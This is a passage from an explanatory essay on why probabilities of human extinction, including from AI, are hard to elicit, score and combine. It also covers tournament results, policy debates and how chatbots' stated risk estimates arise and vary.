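Before these results came out, the economist Matt Clancy argued in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) for trusting the superforecasters. One of his reasons was that participants who better predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Another was a project in which specialists estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and Clancy took their record as slight evidence that specialists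 are too pessimistic. He called the evidence on track records scant, and the tournament's results do not strengthen it.

The results do not vindicate the experts either. The experts nearly tied with the superforecasters in overall accuracy, but they were closer to the truth on AI benchmarks and further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. On all three subjects they had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or specialists may tend to expect rapid advances in their own field, and AI happened to advance rapidly. Four related questions about AI are too few to tell which explanation is right.

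The questions also limit what we can learn from the comparison. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. On average, individual participants did no better than simple rules that assume either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. A forecaster can do well on questions like these just by being cautious, but that would not help them predict an event that breaks every trend.

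Short-range accuracy can indicate long-range accuracy when the short and long questions are about the same thing. In Tetlock's 25-year study, the nuclear specialists were ahead early, and their accuracy then declined more slowly than the border forecasters'. Five-year and 25-year questions about whether Pakistan will test a bomb concern the same event, but an AI's exam score in 2024 is a different matter from whether AI will kill everyone.

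The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will provide somewhat better tests. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, and any use of nuclear weapons that causes heavy casualties. The answers will come eight years after the forecasts, so the organisers will be able to check whether people who forecast well over that longer period see more danger than people who forecast badly.

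## Why small probabilities of unprecedented events are hard to elicit

The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 cover subjects such as electricity and global temperature, so they will test the extinction forecasts only indirectly. Because nobody can correct those forecasts against a series of outcomes, people's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and a group's combined figure depends on the method of averaging.

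### What scoring can't settle

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of human extinction in the next 25 years and another gives 10%. The first therefore gives survival a 99% chance and the second 90%, which is a ratio of only 1.1. If humanity survives, a judge who had trusted them equally should put the chance that the first was right at about 52%.

For the odds to reach 20 to 1, the judge would need 32 independent periods of 25 years without an extinction, or 800 years, because 1.1 to the power of 32 is about 21. Telling a forecast of 1% from one of 0.0001% would take 299 such periods, or about 7,500 years. In the first comparison, an extinction would favour the more worried forecaster by ten to one, but no one would survive to score the forecasts.

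Tournaments get around part of this problem by asking many questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why scores can rank forecasters even though nobody knows the true probabilities. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so differences in score over many questions come from the squared error in the stated probabilities, plus luck.

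Scoring forecasts by squared error hardly penalizes mistakes about small probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million has overstated the risk by a factor of ten thousand, but the expected penalty is only about 0.0001 points, the same as for saying 51% when the truth is 50%. Luck can easily outweigh a difference that small. In the simulations for *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), contestants of equal underlying skill got scores that had little to do with how accurate their probabilities happened to be.

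The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more extreme example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would rank first, an organiser would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about 100 million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

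Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, which was too few to detect this kind of error, but an organiser who asked only about rare events might be able to detect it.

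Karger wants to do something similar with rare events whose frequency is already known. As a demonstration in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure was around 1 in 50,000. One person's guess can't show which way of asking works best, but researchers can find out by repeating the exercise with hundreds of people. Karger said in 2024 that early results from such an experiment showed that some methods were more accurate than others. Wasps have killed people in every year on record, however, so a method that works for wasp stings may not work for an unprecedented event like human extinction from AI.

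The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. Researchers run into the same problem when they combine forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which used forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 world events, replaced every 0 with 0.1% and every 1 with 99.9%. This change makes little difference to a forecast about an election, but for extinction it could turn "impossible" into 1 in 1,000, which equals Ord's estimate for climate change.

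Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates from people who are unsure. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. That answer is sensible, but a reader could easily conclude that the forecaster believes the true risk is close to 5%.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on a different kind of task. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that the research programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and never aimed to measure the probability of extreme events. They were answering Nassim Taleb, a critic of forecasting who had accused the programme of pretending to measure it. They described the two approaches as complementary. Superforecasting tries to predict events correctly without too many false alarms, whereas Taleb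 wants warnings about dangers to the whole system even if many prove false.

### Percentages, odds and lists of causes

The most striking evidence about question wording comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked people on the internet.

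The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It gave them eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

The format and the examples had both changed, so the result can't show which mattered more. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, suspects that both mattered. People mostly see "1 in X" odds in lotteries, and mostly see percentages between 1 and 100, so each format draws answers toward its usual range. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed giving one group examples in percentages and another examples in odds, which would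 separate the two effects.

The institute tried removing the lowest probabilities from the list of examples. Several people then chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might have no sense of how small the numbers were, or might be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk was very low. If the second explanation is right, their "1 in 30 million" meant something closer to "very unlikely" than to that exact probability.

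The same may be true of some high answers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would call optimistic.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the second format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their median for extinction by 2100 would fall from 3% to 0.003%. By September 2024 the institute had not run the test on either group. In Grace's surveys, wording also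 affected AI researchers' answers, which suggests that technical knowledge gives only limited protection against such effects.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate partly because they have no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which restricts how wrong the guess can be. The probability of extinction, by contrast, could be 1%, one in a million or one in a trillion. titotal adds that people often mistake a high number for a modest one. In his example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes says there is a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high.

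Specialists also find it hard to state probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to estimate thousands of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. When they marked several estimates on one line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. Another method was to imagine 100 patients and say how many would have a given symptom or outcome. This is easier, but a probability below 1 in 100 requires imagining a fraction of a patient. Choosing between lotteries took too long, and some of the hypothetical lotteries involved situations that the doctors found unethical or hard to picture.

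#### Listing causes separately

People usually give an event a higher probability when a question lists its possible causes one by one. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students instead estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing the causes made estimates for unnatural deaths less accurate, raising them from 32% to 53% when the true figure was about 8%.

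Leaving a cause off a list has the reverse effect. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and left several of the main branches out of some people's version. The omission should have raised the estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but raised it only to 14%.

Both effects could distort a comparison of AI and climate change. A questionnaire that divided AI risk into loss of control, war, engineered diseases and accidents, but had a single line for climate change, would tend to inflate AI's share. The 2022 tournament asked about AI and nuclear war but not climate change, so participants may have given climate change too little thought when estimating the total risk of extinction.

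Splitting one route to disaster into successive steps, as Carlsmith does with six, tends to lower the estimated probability. titotal cites the American forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as nearly unrelated, when a candidate strong enough to survive the first few had a much better than even chance in the rest.

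#### When a forecast of votes looks like a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its AI panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

The share of panellists someone expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability they give that scenario. Someone might be certain that AI progress will fall between two scenarios and that 30% of the panel will choose the slower one. They would correctly answer 30% on the survey, despite having no uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. The institute accepted the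 criticism and reworded its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

The original wording would have been harmless if everyone expected the panel to be unanimous. If someone thought there was a 23% chance that all the panellists would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none would, their expected vote share for "rapid" would also be 23%. But the scenarios describe broad states of the world, and experts could easily disagree about which one had occurred.

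### Combining forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

Once people have given their forecasts, someone has to combine them. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 9.2% and the median is 1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability into odds (1% becomes 1 to 99, or about 0.0101), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which here is 0.3%.

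| Method | Original forecasts | If the lowest were 0.0000001% | If the highest were 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.2% |

A report could therefore describe the same five opinions as "nearly one in ten", using the mean, or "about 1 in 300", using the geometric mean. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person. The geometric mean is very sensitive to how many zeros the least worried person writes after the decimal point, and it falls to zero if that person answers 0%. If researchers replaced that 0% with 0.1%, as in the study of 44 superforecasters, the geometric mean would be 1.3%, higher than the 0.3% produced by the original answer of 0.0001%.

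The right way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of them has the right model of the world and nobody knows which, the mean is correct. There is then a one in five chance that the risk is 40%, and that possibility alone adds 8 percentage points to the mean. If all five are estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some multiple, the geometric mean is a better guess. The median is useful mainly because one extreme answer can't move it far.

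All three averages can be wrong when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people each give an event a 10% chance, then each finds a separate piece of evidence that lowers their estimate to 1%. Every kind of average gives 1%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence should give about 0.09%. If the two people had instead read the same article, 1% would be correct. Most people who forecast the risk from AI have read many of the same arguments, so it is hard to know how many independent opinions a panel of 30 contains.

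Real forecasts of AI risk are at least as spread out as the five invented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. titotal shows that AI experts disagreed even more about extinction over roughly the next five years, with answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

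Readers can also mistake a precise estimate of a group's median for agreement within the group. Commenters on the tournament's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for the total risk of extinction looked narrow, with the top of the superforecasters' interval only twice the bottom. Another commenter explained that these intervals measure how precisely the survey estimated the median forecast. They do not measure each forecaster's uncertainty or how far the median might be from the truth.

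In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the argument about averages to step-by-step estimates like Carlsmith's. The essay's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, far below the 7% to 35% range that the essay contest's organisers had considered reasonable. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. But a policy has to work in the dangerous cases as well as the typical one. In the online discussion of the essay, a defender of the geometric mean accepted that the simple mean also had a reasonable argument behind it.

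### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base AI policy on probabilities of extinction, partly for democratic reasons. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may not believe in the danger, so officials owe them an explanation of the probability behind the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible justifications for such a probability: past cases, a reliable theory and the forecaster's record.

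Past cases help in estimating an event's probability only if they are similar enough to it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's point that a single event belongs to many classes, each of which may give it a different probability. A 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, for instance, has a much lower chance of reaching 61 when classed with tuberculosis patients than when classed with Englishmen of 50. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it used for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these gives any information about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

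Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data only cover attacks of up to a few thousand deaths, so the calculation extends the pattern across another seven orders of magnitude. A very slight downward curve in the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times lower, and a new weapon could make it much higher.

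Asteroid impacts are a rare case in which both data and theory can be used to estimate the danger. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can estimate how often larger ones happen, and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

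This argument also applies to climate change. An estimate of the chance that warming leads to extinction, whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, depends on judgement too.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI forecaster to someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Those correct predictions would not make the announcement more credible. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did show skill over 25 years, but on questions about their own subject.

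In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, published a week after Hubinger's warning, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) made this case more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that a rain forecast depends on physics and long records, whereas Hubinger's 10% depends on his reputation. She thought combining many experts' estimates would only turn many baseless numbers into one. She also worried that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos of politicians.

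Shendruk is right that the percent sign makes the claim sound more scientific than it is. But she goes too far when she says studies show that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, since specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons in Tetlock's study. Her article also shows how easily these estimates change as people repeat them. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

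#### Decisions that assume a probability anyway

Karger replies that people who make decisions about AI already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. If nobody gives a figure, it is hard to tell whether two legislators disagree about the danger or about the remedy. Published estimates let people say that they are more or less worried than a given group, and explain why. Economists have collected inflation forecasts for this purpose since the 1960s, and Karger would like to track beliefs about extinction the same way.

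Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked for Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in forecasting. She argued that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that they work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they support forecasts of measurable milestones, but they object to using forecasts of extinction to justify policy.

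Some people go further and claim that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a government would spend up to $1 million to save a life. Saving all 8 billion people would then be worth $8 quadrillion, and a $10 billion safety measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth buying if the risk were above 1 in 80,000. A government that turned it down would seem to be assuming a lower risk.

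But officials might doubt that the measure would work. If they thought it would reduce the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, they could reject it even if they believed the risk was 1 in 1,000. Their decision therefore reveals less about the risk they assumed than this argument suggests, though it shows that they made some assumption about the risk and the measure's effect together.

Karger recommends using the forecasts to check whether a decision changes when one group's number replaces another's. The $10 billion measure is worth buying at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so a government could approve it without deciding which group to believe. By the same arithmetic, a $10 trillion measure with equal effect would be worth buying only if the risk were above 1.25%. Only the experts' figure is that high, so anyone who recommends the measure has to defend a particular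 estimate. Neither measure would be worth buying at the public's 1 in 30 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in this sort of calculation, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development when billions of lives are at stake, whether the 1% was measured or made up. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Karger gives similar advice, but Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can choose such policies without any forecasts of extinction.

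Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious about their own predictions, saying that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about which policies raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is defensible in politics, but it can't show that the true probability is low.

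### Ranges and forecasts for different choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, also dislike p(doom), but for a different reason. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on their book's website, criticises single probabilities because they hide what society might choose to do.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause extinction whatever governments do. Ben thinks the chance is 55% if they do nothing and 5% if they impose strict limits, but he gives them only a 10% chance of acting. Ben's overall figure is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5%, which is also 50%, but only Ben thinks the limits would greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people who hear Ben's 50% may assume he means what Ana means and give up on preventing a disaster that they could have prevented.

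They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response. Climate scientists already do something similar when they give separate ranges of warming for different emissions scenarios. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that this is harder for AI because there is no equally clear baseline. Climate scientists can use a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product that people will buy. Forecasters who imagine AI "without safety work" may therefore be imagining very different things.

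The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make conditional forecasts more systematic. Between 2022 and 2023 it worked with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters on "conditional trees", which link the long-term risk from AI to events observable sooner. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change their estimate of the risk. Their estimate of extinction risk is still an untested judgement, but they can revise it as they learn which of the earlier events occur.

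Others prefer to give a range. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreeing with an interviewer's range of more than 10% and less than 90%, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." These answers are more honest than "30%" from someone who has no reason to prefer 30% to 20%. In formal elicitation, experts often give the range first. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes two such methods, IDEA and SHELF, in which experts give a lower and an upper limit before their best estimate, which gives them a chance to consider both extremes first.

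Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, sets out a more formal version for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence firmly supports only one star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. He attributes the gap between the two figures to ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

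Applied to AI, this divides an expert's opinion into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against one, and ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another might mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which also gives 25% if the ignorance is left out, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. They give the same number, even though the first expert claims to know a lot about the danger and the second almost nothing. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask anyone who gives a probability how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

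The answers would still be subjective, and experts could be as wrong about the strength of their evidence as about the probability. A range can also be too wide to use. An official who hears "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" knows enough to decide on the $10 billion measure, but the $10 trillion measure is worth buying at 10% and not at 0.1%, so the official must still decide which part of the range to take more seriously.

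## What a chatbot's stated probability is worth

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 of the language models behind chatbots the general question from Grace's survey of AI researchers, word for word. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

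Like the survey's 5%, the models' 10% has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, so it isn't a probability of extinction by 2050. The models' estimates are also far closer to each other than the experts' are. How much that agreement is worth depends on how a chatbot produces its number.

### Where the number comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. That text includes many of the published estimates, so "5%" and "10%" are likely ways to continue a sentence about the risk from AI. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

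Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which changes its tone and how readily it gives a figure. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how likely AI was to make humans extinct. The answer began "Nobody knows" and contained no percentage. Kauk's prompt required a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format, which did not allow for that reply.

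Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the number may come directly from a recent article. Kauk turned web search off, yet 18% of the models' explanations still mentioned surveys, polls, forecasters or experts. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

A model's stated probability is different from the probabilities it calculates internally, though the two are easy to confuse. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that a stated probability is a sequence of tokens, such as "Confidence: 80%". Suppose a model is about to write its figure for extinction and calculates a 40% chance that the next token is "5", a 30% chance that it is "10", and a 30% chance that it is something else. It writes "5%". The 40% is how likely the model was to write that figure, not how likely extinction is.

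How often an answer appears across many chats is yet another measure. If the model in this example answered at once, about 40 of 100 fresh chats would contain "5%". If it wrote out some reasoning first, the reasoning would vary between chats, and the figure might too. Counting yes-or-no answers can mislead even more. Opper, which publishes polls of AI models, asked six of them whether AI would exterminate humanity by 2031, and all six answered no. A model that put the chance at 1% would also have answered no, so the result doesn't imply a probability of zero.

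### How the answers vary

Kauk asked each model the question five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for only 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest came from differences between runs. By a rough calculation, repeated answers from the same model have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 7% from one chatbot and 12% from another may be due to chance. Averaging five runs removes most of this noise.

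More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect better judgment, but they may also reflect training on more of the writing about AI risk. Kauk also calls price an imperfect measure of capability. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates were closer together.

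Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate but widened the range it gave around that estimate, mostly upward.

#### Asking for an original calculation

Opper also told chatbots to build their own mathematical model of the risk "from first principles", ignore all published estimates, and report the result without adjusting it. The median of 49 answers was 21%, with a range of 1% to 64%. The question covered catastrophes and mass suffering as well as extinction, which would tend to raise the figures. The range was several times wider than Kauk's, which suggests that published estimates help keep chatbots' answers close to one another.

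The calculations deserve little trust. In four of them, the reported result does not match the model's own inputs.

| Model | Result from its own inputs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 pro | 24% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 7.8% | 12% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 10.6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 pro miscalculated its total hazard as 0.01, when its formula and inputs give 0.27. Grok 4 multiplied three probabilities to get 7.8% and then added an unexplained allowance for surprises. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and lowered it to 7% for "uncertainty". DeepSeek R1 calculated 37.5% for its last step, then used 50% "for simplicity".

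Even with correct arithmetic, these estimates would have been unreliable, because their inputs were guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of calculation to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a complex failure into smaller events that engineers could observe. The method works when people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't yet do for advanced AI. A model that writes "probability of misalignment: 0.4" is using the reactor engineers' method without comparable data. Users also can't remove the influence of estimates in the model's training text by telling it to ignore them.

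#### Wording and argument

Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to rank the ways AI might cause human extinction, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026). All four chatbots rated people's misuse of AI a more pressing threat than AI attacking people. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and almost none named malicious use.

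These results conflict less than they seem to. Misuse can be the more urgent danger today even if loss of control is more likely to kill everyone, and Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely AI catastrophe. But someone who saw only one of the results would get a very different idea of what chatbots "think" depending on which one they saw.

Presenting a question as fiction can also affect the answer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models made worse forecasts when the prompt asked for them as part of a story, even when given the same news articles.

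Argument can change a chatbot's figure substantially. In one debate that Opper staged between models, Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate for extinction from AI from 25% to 10%. Its explanation cited other models' arguments that people are spread widely across the planet and that isolated groups would probably survive. Those arguments are good but familiar, and if the model had weighed them carefully at the start, hearing them again would not have cut its estimate by more than half. A user may also get a higher or lower number by arguing for one.

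### Whether developers tilt the answers

AI companies have a conflict of interest because they train the chatbots that answer questions about the dangers of AI. This could bias the answers in either direction. A company might want its product to sound harmless, or it might want the product to sound powerful and itself responsible. ChatGPT's replies sounded to Cribb like those of an AI corporation rather than an individual scientist, but one person's impression of one conversation is weak evidence.

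The models in Kauk's study came from 33 developers. Those from Chinese companies gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American ones, with odds about 1.25 times as high (for example, about 12% instead of 10%). Models that anyone can download gave much the same answers as those that companies keep private. Models from a large developer would stand out if it had pushed all their estimates close to zero, but not if it had pushed them from 15% to 10%, or if every developer's models shared a bias because they all use similar text and training methods.

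A better test would compare the same model's estimates before and after the later stages of training, for AI and for other risks such as nuclear war. If that training lowered the estimate for AI and did not change the others, bias from the training would be the natural explanation. Kauk proposes another test: train models on text that omits the published estimates and see whether they still give 10%.

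He did not ask chatbots about climate change, so his study can't show which risk they rank higher. Like the surveys of AI researchers, it also lacks a control to show whether the figure for AI is just a stock answer about remote disasters.

### Language models in place of experts

Researchers use language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, and some use them as forecasters. Harford described one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Models are cheap, answer immediately and don't refuse out of annoyance at the questions.

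In Kauk's comparison, the models' median estimate of 10% falls between the AI researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, so a panel of models would give a passable idea of the middle of the group. But the researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times the models' 4.6. A government that consulted only models would not learn that about one researcher in twenty put the risk at 70% or more, or that others put it at zero. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

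### How well stated confidence matches results

Researchers can check whether a model's confidence is justified on questions with known answers. They usually ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, then group the answers by stated probability. If a model is right on 70 of the 100 questions where it stated 90%, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

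A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated probabilities don't help readers tell which answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of random guesses with calibrated confidence. That sounds impossible, but overconfidence can easily produce it. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time gets a Brier score of about 0.19. A model that is right three-quarters of the time and always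 states 100% gets 0.25, which is worse.

Small models are especially prone to overstating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) state close to the maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not the answers are right. The probabilities they calculate for their tokens distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages do.

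Models can contain useful information about their own accuracy without expressing it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in models' internal activity that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks the confidence they state. The similarity between the two patterns was below 0.04, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence followed the first pattern greatly reduced the gap between that confidence and their actual accuracy.

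These methods all need many questions with known answers, either to find the signal or to train the model, and there are none about human extinction. A developer could make a chatbot's confidence well calibrated on chemistry and history, but nobody could check whether its estimates of extinction risk had improved too.

### Chatbots against superforecasters

Forecasting is a closer test, because the answers don't exist yet and the model can't have memorised them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known comparison, ForecastBench, which scores probabilities for yes-or-no events. As Epoch AI explains, some questions come from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The results appear on a scale called the Brier Index:

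Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts get 100, and answering 50% to everything gets 50.

AI systems have quickly improved at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model in its sample a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

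The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered different questions from most of the AI systems, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the models were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

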